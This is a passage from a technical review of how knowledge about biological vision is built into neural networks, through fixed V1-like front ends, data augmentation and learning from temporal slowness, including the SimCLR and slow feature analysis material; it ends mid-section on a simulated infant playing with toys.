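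Piper and colleagues tested whether the front end adds anything to good data augmentation by combining it with PRIME, a strong augmentation method. On corrupted images, ResNet50 with PRIME reached 52.6% accuracy, and adding the V1 front end raised this only to 53.4%. Averaged over a wider range of attacks, the front end doubled accuracy from 14.3% to 28.7%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by two points. So augmentation helps much more against corruption, and the front end still helps against attacks.

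EVNet puts a model of the retina and the thalamus before the V1 stage. This model has filters that compare a small central spot with its surroundings, steps that adjust for overall brightness and local contrast, and its own noise. EVNet scored 53.8% under the mild attacks and 41.9% on corrupted images, a few points above VOneNet, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 70.4%. It also relied on shape more than VOneNet or ResNet50 did, though texture still guided about half of its choices when the two conflicted.

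Removing the V1 block from EVNet changed little. Accuracy under attack fell by two points, to 51.8%, while accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose by about a point. A front end without Gabor filters can therefore provide nearly all of the benefit if it has other fixed filters and noise. This is evidence against V1 in particular having special value, though it still supports copying early vision. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) likewise criticises VOneNet for leaving out the retina, and proposes a filter based on the electrical connections between retinal cells.

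The noise that contributes most to a VOneNet's robustness also makes the network less similar to the brain on another measure, the straightness of its representations of video. When successive frames of a video pass through a network, their representations trace a path, and a straighter path makes the next frame easier to predict. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured the curvature of these paths. In several biologically inspired models, the path became steadily straighter from layer to layer. In a VOneNet, the filters straightened the path, but the noise layer then made it far more curved than the path of the raw pixels, and the later layers did not undo this.

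Researchers have also tried training networks to learn this prior instead of building it into the architecture. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a network trained simultaneously on ImageNet and recordings from macaque V1. The network learned to focus more on the important regions of an image than on noise.

### Whether networks would learn the filters anyway

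One objection to wiring in Gabor filters is that it wastes effort, because training produces them anyway. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, learned many filters that look like those of V1 cells.

Lindsey and colleagues explain how oriented filters might arise. They trained a network on greyscale photographs, with the first two layers representing the retina and the rest the brain. They varied the number of channels leaving the retinal layers to imitate the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve. With 32 channels, and so no bottleneck, the second layer developed mostly oriented filters. With four channels or fewer, it developed filters that compare a centre with its surroundings, like those of retinal cells, and oriented filters appeared one layer later. The oriented units took input mainly from centre-surround units lined up along their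 preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed.

The bottleneck produces the retinal filters, while the oriented filters appear with or without it. Narrower bottlenecks made the network classify less accurately, so the result is more useful for explaining biology than for building better networks. It suggests that V1 could have evolved to support ordinary recognition under a tight limit on wiring.

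Training doesn't always produce V1-like filters, though. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, learned first-layer filters that looked like patches of opposing colours rather than stripes. On a score of how Gabor-like the filters were, standard training reached 1.99 and random weights 1.73, with a spread of about 0.5 in each case. The untrained network also matched human V1 recordings better than the trained one. Lindsey and colleagues used the same photographs with the colour removed, which may be why their filters came out differently.

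The other reply is that filters that look similar can still leave a network fragile. VOneNet supports this less than it first appears to, because without noise its filters added only those four points under attack. *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020) tested fixed Gabor filters with no added noise. The researchers planted a false clue in the CIFAR-10 training images, such as a single coloured pixel whose position and colour depended on the category. Two standard networks scored almost perfectly when the test images had the same clue. Without it, their accuracy fell to near chance, or somewhat above it for one network in the single-pixel case. Training on clean images first didn't help. A network that had reached nearly 90% without the pixel came to depend on it completely after further training with it, and scored 0% when the pixel pointed to the wrong category.

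They then replaced the first layer of one network with 64 fixed Gabor filters, covering eight orientations, four stripe positions and two shapes. When the stripes were at least four or five pixels wide, accuracy was almost the same whether the single-pixel clue was present, misleading or absent. Faint random noise across the whole image still had some effect.

With this protection, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images dropped from about 95% to about 70%. Malhotra and colleagues attribute part of the drop to removing colour and using only one stripe width per network, which is plausible, since VOneNet kept colour and a range of stripe widths and lost much less accuracy. They also argue that some of the lost accuracy had come from fine detail that people ignore. They don't claim that the filters make a network recognise shapes. A false clue broad enough to pass through the filters would mislead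 the network just as well, and any front end that discards fine detail might give similar protection.

Most of this evidence comes from networks designed around 2020 or earlier and trained on ImageNet or much smaller datasets. Even the 2025 work used ResNet50, a 2015 design, as its main test case, and the two other networks that Piper and colleagues tried were also convolutional. It is an open question whether a fixed V1 would help a vision transformer, which drops the convolutional prior, or a network trained on hundreds of times more images.

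## Altered copies of an image: augmentation as knowledge about perception

Augmentation puts a prior into the training data instead of the network's architecture. Each time a photograph comes up in training, the program alters it at random and keeps its label, so the network learns to give the same answer for every version. According to *ActiveAugment* (2026), the training of LeNet-5, an early network for recognizing handwritten digits, already used sheared and rotated images, and the training of AlexNet added changes in brightness and contrast.

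### The assumption behind an augmentation

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) writes the assumption as X ≈ gX. Here X is a labelled image drawn at random from the data, g is any transformation from a chosen set, such as rotations, and ≈ means the two sides have roughly the same probability distribution. If this holds, a rotated picture of a bird is about as likely as an upright one, and rotated copies are more data of the same kind.

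The assumption is literally false for many augmentations, since few photographs show birds upside down. Researchers usually rely on a weaker claim about human perception, that people would give the altered picture the same label. Anyone can check this by looking at a few altered pictures.

### Augmentation against generic regularisation

In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. Engineers usually use weight decay and dropout to discourage a large network from memorising its training examples. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units at each training step. Neither uses any knowledge about images.

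The researchers trained three convolutional networks (All-CNN, a wide residual network and DenseNet) on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. Light augmentation used left-right flips and shifts of up to 10% of the image size. Heavier augmentation added scaling, rotation, shearing, and changes of contrast and brightness. They did not tune the augmentations and required only that objects generally stay recognisable. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percent, over a network with no augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

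| Augmentation | Without weight decay and dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | 3.02 |
| Light | 8.46 | 7.88 |
| Heavier | 8.68 | 7.92 |

These gains are relative, so 8.46% would raise accuracy from 80% to about 86.8%. Augmentation alone did slightly better than augmentation combined with weight decay and dropout. The original designers had tuned these networks with weight decay and dropout, yet removing both improved accuracy in four of the eight combinations of network and dataset.

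The 3.02% average overstates the benefit of weight decay and dropout because it leaves out the wide residual network on ImageNet, where they lowered accuracy by 6.22%. Including that network as one of eight equally weighted cases would lower the average to about 1.9%. The difference between light and heavier augmentation is tiny compared with the spread between cases, and the heavier scheme helped on the CIFAR datasets but not on ImageNet.

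Hernández-García and König also cite Christopher Bishop, who showed in 1995 that weight decay is roughly equivalent to training on examples with a little random noise added. Dropout has a similar interpretation. So both methods resemble augmentation without any knowledge of images, and the gap between 3% and 8.5% roughly measures how much a little of that knowledge adds.

The gap widened with less training data. When trained on a tenth of the images, networks with light augmentation alone kept 67.6% of their full-data accuracy, while networks that also had weight decay and dropout kept 60.9%. Without augmentation, networks kept about 58.7% with or without weight decay and dropout. This comparison is less fair than the main one because the researchers did not retune weight decay and dropout for the smaller datasets.

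### Training for invariance directly

Standard augmentation gives the network no signal that two altered copies come from the same photograph. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images, a new version of each picture appears about every 390 training steps. In *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019) tested whether a network trained this way still becomes invariant to the alterations, as the ventral stream increasingly does from one area to the next.

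They used a version of All-CNN with nine convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with the heavier scheme. To compare two images at a given layer, they took the difference between the two activations of each unit, squared it and averaged over the units. Calling this distance d, the invariance score of an image x is

score = 1 − d(x, altered copy of x) ÷ average d(x, other images)

If the altered copy lies at a distance of 0.2 and other images lie at 0.8 on average, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the alteration changed nothing at that layer, and a score of 0 means the altered copy is as far away as the other images are on average.

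They computed the score for all 10,000 test images, using five randomly altered copies of each. In the standard network, no layer was more invariant than the raw pixels, even though the network had seen these kinds of alteration throughout training. It had learned to give altered copies the same label without representing them alike in its intermediate layers.

The remedy was to put several altered copies of each picture into the same batch and add a term to the loss for each layer:

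invariance loss = average d between copies of the same picture ÷ average d between all pairs in the batch

With the same distances as before, the invariance loss is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Without the division, the network could lower the loss just by shrinking all its activations. The total loss is 0.9 times the ordinary classification loss plus a weighted sum of the invariance losses. The weights add up to 0.1 and, in imitation of the ventral stream, grow exponentially with depth, so that the last layer counts ten times as much as the first. Over nine layers, the weights would run from about 0.003 to 0.027.

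With the new term, invariance rose from layer to layer, except in the last, which classification probably dominates. Training took about 10% longer. Accuracy was 92.2%, which the researchers describe as similar to the standard network's 91.5%. They measured invariance only to the kinds of alteration used in training and left for later the question of whether the new features match brain recordings better.

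### Why crops need colour distortion

In these experiments, labels still supplied most of the supervision. SimCLR uses no labels, so the choice of alterations determines nearly everything the network learns. Chen and colleagues studied that choice by training networks with one or two alterations at a time. They tested cropping, cutting out a patch, colour distortion, rotation, noise, blur and an edge filter. Because ImageNet photographs come in different sizes, they always cropped and resized them first. They then applied the alteration under test to only one of the two copies, which made every network perform worse but allowed a clean comparison between alterations.

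No single alteration produced a good representation, although the networks could match the pairs almost perfectly. Combining two alterations made the matching harder but the representation much better. Random cropping with random colour distortion worked best.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that without colour distortion, the network can take a shortcut. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each intensity, is enough to match them. A network can pair two crops of a beach by their proportions of blue and yellow without representing anything in the scene. Colour distortion makes the histograms of the two crops differ, so the network has to use something else they share.

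Stronger colour distortion improved SimCLR but slightly hurt a network trained on labels. Raising the strength from one-eighth to full took SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur took it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7% and then 75.4%. If colour distortion helped because object identity does not depend on colour, it should have helped both networks. It seems to help SimCLR mainly by preventing the network from matching copies of an image by their colours, a safeguard the supervised network did not need.

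*Feature Dropout* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from common practice. If researchers wanted invariance to colour, they could convert every image to greyscale, but they rarely do because later tasks often need colour. The paper also observes that repeated brightening or darkening eventually turns every image plain white or black, so no label can be strictly invariant to changes of brightness.

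SimCLR can train for invariance to colour and still be useful partly because Chen and colleagues discard its projection head after training. They added rotation to the training alterations and then tried to predict each picture's rotation from the trained network. A classifier got 25.6% right from the projection head's output, where guessing gives 25%, and 67.6% right from the encoder's output, which the projection head takes as input. The projection head had become invariant to rotation, while the encoder had kept much of the information about it.

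### Separating content from style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what a network should learn from altered copies under ideal conditions. They treat an image as the output of a fixed function f of hidden variables, such as an object's shape, position and colour. Content is the block of variables that the augmentation never changes, and style is the block that it may change. An image is then x = f(c, s), and its altered copy is x′ = f(c, s′), with the same content c and a new style s′. Unlike the disentanglement research that Locatello and colleagues criticised, this setup does not need the variables to be independent.

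The theorem closest to contrastive learning concerns an encoder g that minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

Minimizing the squared distance brings the two members of a pair together. The entropy H of the outputs is higher the more evenly they spread over their range, so the H term prevents collapse. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are very many negatives. According to the theorem, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum computes a one-to-one function of the content, so it keeps everything about c and nothing about s beyond what can be inferred from c.

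The theorem has several conditions:

- The function f is smooth and invertible, so that two different scenes never produce the same image.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of values is possible.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and the changes cover a whole region around its old value.
- The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables.
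- There is unlimited data, and training finds the true minimum.

Some function of the content alone spreads its outputs perfectly evenly and gives both members of every pair the same output, so it achieves the best possible value on both parts of the objective. Any other minimiser must match it on both parts. If its output depended on style anywhere, some possible change of style would alter that output, and the two members of a pair would get different outputs. The proof then shows that a smooth function with evenly spread outputs cannot give different contents the same output.

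The pairs supply the assumption that was missing in the disc example, where images alone are not enough to separate position from size. If each pair shows discs of the same size in different positions, an encoder with one output can satisfy the objective only by encoding size.

In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the learned representation explained 98–100% of the variation in content. It explained 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content and 80% when style depended on content, presumably because content then predicts much of the style.

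A test on images worked less well. The researchers rendered seven kinds of object, including a teapot and a hare, with known positions, rotations, lighting and colours. They made some pairs by editing the finished image, as SimCLR does, and others by changing the hidden variables and rendering the scene again. They then predicted the hidden variables from the representation. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and guessing the object at random would score about 0.14.

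| How the two members of a pair differ | Object | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Same scene rendered in new colours | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The object is the same in every pair, so it counts as content in all four rows and the encoder should always recover it. After training on small crops alone, the representation encoded the background colour perfectly and the object not at all. This strongly supports the conjecture about colour histograms. Re-rendering the scene worked where editing the picture failed. The researchers explain that colour distortion produces colour mixtures that no scene in their world could have, and that edits tend to change several hidden variables together, which breaks the theorem's conditions.

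The larger limitation is that "content" means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network learns what the researcher chose to preserve, but not that the choice was right. For this reason, the paper advises particular care with medical images.

### Which changes people actually see

Some standard augmentations resemble changes that an observer sees. Shifting is like an object's image moving across the retina, scaling is like the object approaching or receding, and changing brightness and contrast is like the object passing from sun into shade. Crops loosely resemble the small samples that the fovea takes. Other augmentations, such as turning a face green, do not resemble ordinary visual experience. Neither does solarisation, which inverts only the brightest parts of an image and is used in many self-supervised methods.

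Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, criticise standard training for including colour jitter, which people are unlikely to experience, and leaving out changes of viewpoint, which they experience constantly. A program cannot produce a new viewpoint by editing a photograph, because the photograph does not show the far side of the object.

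They therefore rendered three-dimensional models from 90 viewpoints each, without texture, on a black background. They trained networks on ten object classes with one natural kind of change at a time: position, size, rotation, brightness, contrast or viewpoint. A network trained only to judge whether two images showed the same object was more than 90% accurate on ten unseen classes for every change except viewpoint. On photographs of real objects, accuracy fell by about 16% for viewpoint and about 4% for the other changes. Ordinary classifiers also transferred their invariances to new classes after training on as few as 50 objects.

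A convolutional network can learn an invariance from a few classes and apply it to others, much as a person recognises an unfamiliar object after it has moved. However, the images were very simple, and the network had the most difficulty with the most natural change.

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) studied which changes account for the differences between real photographs. They transformed one of two ImageNet pictures of the same class and checked whether a trained network then represented the pair as more similar. If brightening one picture of a dog brings its representation closer to that of another, then brightness is one way pictures of dogs vary.

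No transformation made pairs more similar across all classes. The best single transformation for all of ImageNet raised similarity by only 0.02%, while the best one for each class raised it by 3.36% on average. Of these class-specific transformations, 78% changed appearance, such as colour or brightness, and 22% changed geometry. Related classes tended to have the same best transformation. For velvet, wool and other textiles, it was often a rotation, which makes sense because cloth has no right way up.

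This partly justifies colour distortion. Colour often varies within a category, as it does among cars, even though a single car does not change colour as it drives past. Augmentation mixes these two kinds of variation, and only changes in a single object concern perception in the sense of recognising the same thing again. The researchers acknowledge that their method can only find variation that simple edits can imitate, so it cannot detect differences of pose.

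Bouchacourt and colleagues also compared three possible sources of invariance (architecture, augmentation and the training images) and found that it came mostly from the images. Training made both a convolutional network and a vision transformer more invariant to shifts and changes of appearance, but less invariant to rotation and shearing. Standard augmentation added only a little invariance, mainly to shifts. Hernández-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that training left features no more invariant than pixels. One likely reason for the difference is that their alterations combined rotation and shearing with changes of brightness, so gains and losses may have cancelled out. They also compared the trained network with the pixels, whereas Bouchacourt and colleagues compared it with an untrained network.

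Augmentation still improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a small residual network reached 63.5% without it and 70.1% with random resized crops, which vary both the position and the size of the region shown to the network. With only random shifts of up to 30%, the network reached 69.1%, which is surprising because convolution is supposed to handle shifts already.

Another way to test whether the unnatural alterations are necessary is to remove them. Gowda, Arani and Zonooz (2024), in *Can We Break Free from Strong Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning?*, trained SimCLR and two other methods with only crops and flips, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 70% and 72%. They then added a second network that was given only the edges of each picture, and trained the two networks to agree. Accuracy rose to about 87% for all three methods, comparable to training with strong augmentation. Deciding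 that outlines matter is still a human choice, but one closer to how people recognise things.

### When an invariance removes what a task needs

Flower recognition is the standard example of a task that colour jitter harms. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) trained networks with increasing amounts of jitter. The stronger the jitter, the less the representation contained about colour, and the worse it did at recognising flowers and food. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that colour jitter helps with most ImageNet categories but harms flowers, while rotation does the opposite. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) reports that colour distortion somewhat improved the classification of aurora images but made the representation worse for clustering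 and other uses, so the researchers left it out.

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much information about orientation a network loses when it is trained to ignore rotation. They trained MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, on 100 ImageNet categories. Adding random rotations to the augmentations cut a linear probe's accuracy at telling which way up a picture was from 61.1% to 43.3%. It also lowered object recognition accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%.

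Their solution keeps both kinds of information by connecting the encoder to several projection heads. One head learns to ignore all the alterations, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one. For the colour head, for example, the program makes an extra copy with the same colour change as the original view but a different rotation. That copy is the positive, and copies of the same picture in other colours are negatives. The encoder therefore has to keep colour information to meet the training objectives of all the heads. With colour and rotation heads, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 44.0% at identifying 1,010 species of plants and animals, and from 36.7% to 39.6% on 200 bird species. Accuracy on the original 100 categories fell from 81.0% to 79.2%, but a larger version that joins the outputs of all the heads reached 81.2%.

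The harm is limited. Chen and colleagues tested their largest SimCLR network, trained with strong colour distortion, on other datasets with a linear probe. It scored slightly higher than a network trained with labels on flowers (95.0%) and food (76.9%), but clearly lower on car models (60.0% against 68.8%) and bird species (48.4% against 56.4%). Because they discard the projection head, some colour information probably survives in the encoder, so a loss of colour cannot fully explain the weak results on cars.

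Even cropping, the least controversial augmentation, can teach a network the wrong label. The default setting may keep as little as 8% of a picture's area. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that 12.3% of ImageNet classes did worse with random crops than without, some by up to 22 points. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. A tight crop of a car may show just a wheel, and the program still labels it "car". The network then calls pictures of wheels cars, so the false assumption that cropping preserves the label "car" lowers accuracy on a different class, "wheel".

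They also showed that earlier reports had overestimated the problem. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, but the standard test accepts only one. By the original labels, strong cropping lowered accuracy by more than four points in 83 classes. When the test accepted any label that human annotators had judged correct, only 37 classes lost that much, and none lost more than 11 points. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% by the original labels, but by the corrected labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

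Balestriero and colleagues had earlier tried switching off augmentation for the classes that suffered, but this failed. Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed the cropping for classes such as "car", to which images from other classes were wrongly being assigned. This raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) finds similar problems with methods that blend two training pictures. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that narrows the differences between classes.

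### Choosing augmentations without looking

Since hand-picked augmentations can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, many researchers have tried to automate the choice. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes a move from compute-heavy methods that learned a policy for altering images to lighter ones that don't learn a policy. RandAugment, one of the lighter methods, has only two settings and draws alterations at random from a fixed pool, all at the same strength. Other methods train on hard examples. As *ActiveAugment* describes, MaxUp makes several altered copies of a picture and trains on the one with the largest loss, and AugMax builds mixtures of alterations designed to be hard. *ActiveAugment* treats the selection as an active-learning problem to solve during training.

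None of these procedures checks whether a person would still recognise the result. The perceptual knowledge comes from the pool of alterations that people chose beforehand, and a method that prefers the hardest copy may prefer the least recognisable one. A search also needs a score to improve, usually accuracy on labelled data, so the policy it finds may not suit training without labels. Chen and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a policy found by such a search. It gave the best result for training with labels (77.1%), but SimCLR, which trains without labels, did worse with it (61.1%) than with plain crops and strong colour distortion.

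*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) works backwards from a given representation to the augmentations that would make a self-supervised learner arrive at it. It derives the best augmentations for two common objectives, using kernel models, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Because the derivation starts from the target representation, a researcher still has to decide first which differences between images matter.

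Without changing the augmentation, researchers can also examine which invariances a network has learned. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, chose a unit in the last layer of ResNet50, such as the one for "cup", and searched for images that kept it active while differing as much as possible from the image that activated it most. When they measured the difference in pixels, the search mostly changed brightness and contrast. In the middle layers it changed texture, and in the deep layers it changed pose. The resulting images differed more from the original than shifted or rotated copies did, yet changed the unit's response less, so tests that use only shifted or rotated copies miss much of what a network tolerates. Two-dimensional edits do not alter pose, so the tolerance for it probably came from the variety of the training photographs, as the results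 of Bouchacourt and colleagues suggest.

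## Moments close in time: learning features that change slowly

A person walking past a parked car sees both of its sides within seconds, a change that editing a photograph cannot reproduce. The viewpoint, distance and light change during the walk, while the car stays the same. Under the slowness assumption, two moments close together probably show the same things, so their closeness in time can serve as a training signal.

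The encyclopedia entry *Slow Feature Analysis* (Wiskott, 2014) gives the example of a zebra grazing in the savanna. The scene changes slowly, but whenever the zebra moves or the observer looks elsewhere, black and white stripes pass over a receptor in the observer's retina, and its activity jumps between high and low. A representation of the zebra should change about as slowly as the scene does.

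### Objects that changed during a saccade

Some of the best evidence that brains use this signal comes from an experiment that made it misleading. In *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, Li and DiCarlo (2008) recorded from inferior temporal (IT) cortex while a macaque looked freely at a blank screen. An object appeared at one of two places away from the centre of gaze, and the monkey made a saccade to it. If the object had appeared at one of these places, the computer replaced it with a different object during the saccade, but if it had appeared at the other, it stayed the same.

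If IT neurons learn to tolerate changes of position by linking what the eye sees just before and just after a saccade, the swaps should teach them a false link, but only at the swapped position. As predicted, recorded neurons that had preferred one object to another lost some of that preference at the swapped position, and some reversed it. The neurons kept their preference at the other position.

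Li and DiCarlo (2010), in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation*, repeated the test with size instead of position. For each of 27 recording sites in two monkeys, they chose from 96 objects one that drew a strong response and one that drew a weaker response. An object changed size 100 milliseconds after the monkey began looking at it, and half the time it also turned into the other object. The monkeys saw 800 to 1,600 swaps in two to three hours. At the swapped size, the difference between a site's responses to the two objects shrank by an average of 9.2 spikes per second for every 800 swaps. At the size without swaps, the difference did not change significantly (P = 0.89). Responses to a second pair of objects, which the monkeys did not see during the swaps, did not change either.

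The eye stayed still during these size changes, so the learning does not depend on saccades. Li and DiCarlo also found that normal experience, in which an object keeps its identity as it changes size or position, could build tolerance at sites that lacked it. The monkeys were adults, so the experiments show that timing still adjusts IT neurons after the visual system has matured, but an infant might acquire its first tolerance largely in some other way.

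### From monkey neurons to human recognition

People show a similar effect. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* describes an experiment in which observers made saccades to invented objects called Greebles, some of which systematically changed identity before the eye landed. People rarely notice changes during a saccade, yet the observers became more likely to confuse the original Greeble with its replacement. The effect on accuracy was small, around 3%, whereas the monkey neurons lost about 25% of their selectivity per hour, so it was unclear whether the same process could account for both.

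Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, sought to connect changes in neurons with changes in recognition. Online participants saw a face for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two faces it had been. Between tests, they watched pairs of pictures in quick succession, one medium-sized and one big. For 102 participants, the face changed identity along with its size, and they got worse at telling the two faces apart at the big size. Another 36 participants saw the same face at both sizes and got better. Performance hardly changed for small versions of the faces, which were not in the pairs, or for other faces. A third group of 37 first saw pairs with the same face and then pairs in which the face changed. Their performance rose and then fell.

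The researchers then built a model to predict these changes from the monkey data. It had a simulated population of IT neurons, based on recordings from 168 sites, and a weighted sum of their responses that made the choice between faces. A simple rule changed the neurons after every pair:

change in response to the first picture = α × (response to the second picture − response to the first)

With α set to 0.0016 to match the monkey recordings, 200 repeats of one pair close a little over a quarter of the gap between the two responses, if the response to the second picture does not change.

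The rule can also create a preference. A neuron might respond strongly to face A and weakly to face B at medium size, but equally to both at the big size. Normal pairs raise its response to big A and lower its response to big B, so it begins to prefer A at the big size too.

Although the model was not fitted to the human learning data, it predicted the direction, size and time course of the changes in all three groups quite accurately. When the researchers made α four times larger or smaller, the predictions were clearly wrong. Matching the size of the changes is stronger evidence than matching their direction alone, because a wrong account would be unlikely to get both right. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their assumptions, such as the assumption that monkey and human IT are alike, could have cancelled out. The model also predicted somewhat too much learning after 1,600 pairs.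 It predicted too much learning on easy tasks until they assumed that people guess on roughly a tenth of trials regardless of what they see.

### Slow feature analysis

Modellers had proposed learning from temporal order well before these experiments. Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, described a rule in which a cell strengthens its active connections in proportion to a decaying trace of its own recent activity. If a cell fires for a bar at one position and the bar then moves, the trace is still high, so the cell also strengthens its connections from the new position. After training on sequences of moving patterns, Földiák's network responded the same way to a pattern at different positions, much as complex cells in primary visual cortex do.

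Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, turned the idea into an optimisation problem with an exact solution. The input is a signal x(t) with many components, such as the brightness of each pixel at time t. The task is to find functions that turn the input at each moment into outputs y₁(t), y₂(t) and so on, such that for each output

average over time of (dy/dt)² is as small as possible,

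subject to three constraints:

- The average of y is 0.
- The average of y² is 1.
- Each output is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

The objective is to minimise the mean squared rate of change, which is large for a signal that jumps about and small for one that drifts. Without the second constraint, a constant output would be optimal because its rate of change is zero. Self-supervised methods also have to prevent this collapse. The third constraint stops the second output from duplicating the first and orders the outputs from slowest to fastest.

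The functions use the input from only one moment at a time. As *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a page from Ruhr University Bochum, explains, this prevents them from producing a slow signal by averaging the input over time, which would be easy but useless. Their output can be slow only if it picks out something in the input that changes slowly.

A small example shows how the method works. Suppose the world contains a slow signal s₁ = √2 sin t and a fast one s₂ = √2 sin 10t. The factor √2 gives each a variance of 1 over a full cycle. Their rates of change are √2 cos t and 10√2 cos 10t, so their mean squared rates of change are 1 and 100. The learner has two sensors, and each picks up a mixture:

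x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂

Both mixtures wobble quickly, and neither looks slower than the other.

The first step is to rescale the inputs so that they have a variance of 1 and no correlation. The mixtures are already uncorrelated, because the average of x₁x₂ is 1 − 1 = 0. Each has a variance of 2, so dividing by √2 gives the rescaled inputs z₁ and z₂. Any output y = az₁ + bz₂ with a² + b² = 1 then meets the first two constraints, and only the slowness remains to be minimised. The mean squared rate of change of z₁ is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, and z₂ has the same value. The average product of their two rates of change is (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5. For the output, this gives

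average of (dy/dt)² = 50.5(a² + b²) + 2ab(−49.5) = 50.5 − 99ab

The product ab is at most ½, which happens when a and b are both 1/√2 (or both −1/√2, which only flips the sign of the output). The slowness value is then 50.5 − 49.5 = 1, and the output is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is s₁. Up to sign, the only output uncorrelated with this one has a = 1/√2 and b = −1/√2. Its slowness value is 100, and it recovers s₂.

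Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most, could not separate the two signals here, because every output with a² + b² = 1 has the same variance. With more than two inputs, slow feature analysis collects the average products of the rates of change in a matrix. Its weights are the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, or amount of stretching, gives the slowest output. *Slow Feature Analysis* (Wiskott, 2003), a theoretical companion to the first paper, proves that this method solves the problem.

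In an image, the interesting quantities are rarely weighted sums of pixels. The method therefore computes extra inputs, such as squares and products of the original ones, and then looks for weighted sums of the longer list. The Bochum page illustrates this with a point that rocks quickly along a parabola while the parabola drifts slowly up and down. Neither coordinate changes slowly. But if the parabola is x₂ = x₁² + height, the height is x₂ − x₁², which is a weighted sum once x₁² is on the list.

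The choice of functions limits the method. Wiskott calculated that, with no restriction from the input, the slowest possible output is half a cosine wave spanning the whole recording. A function flexible enough to produce that wave from any film would indicate how much of the film had passed but nothing about its content.

Wiskott and Sejnowski stacked several such stages into a simple model of the visual system and trained it on one-dimensional patterns. The same network learned to ignore position, size, rotation or contrast, and to a lesser degree illumination, depending only on what changed in the training sequences. It generalised to new objects after training on only a few. Performance dropped when it had to learn several invariances at once, which is a concern because position, size and angle usually change together in ordinary viewing.

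### The next frame as the altered copy

SimCLR-style training needs pairs of images that show the same thing, and video already contains them. *Contrastive Learning Through Time* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the contrastive loss but takes its positive pairs from videos of people handling objects. It pairs each frame with one close to it in time, where SimCLR would use an altered copy, and it uses no augmentation.

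The objective is close to slow feature analysis. Pulling neighbouring frames together serves the same purpose as minimising the rate of change, and the negatives serve the same purpose as the constraints. VICReg is even closer, since its requirement that every dimension vary and its penalty on duplicate dimensions are softer versions of the second and third constraints. The main difference is that slow feature analysis uses a fixed list of functions, which allows an exact solution, while a deep network learns its own functions by gradual adjustment and is not guaranteed to find the best answer.

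### Toys in a virtual house

Aubret and colleagues asked how much natural interaction with objects adds to ordinary augmentation, and which parts of the interaction matter. Their simulated infant lives in a near-photorealistic house and plays with toys drawn from 4,179 three-dimensional models in 105 categories. It holds a toy at 65 to 110 centimetres, turns it, and moves it closer or farther away. It can also turn its body towards a neighbouring spot while holding the toy, which changes the background but not the toy. After such a turn it keeps the toy nine times out of ten.

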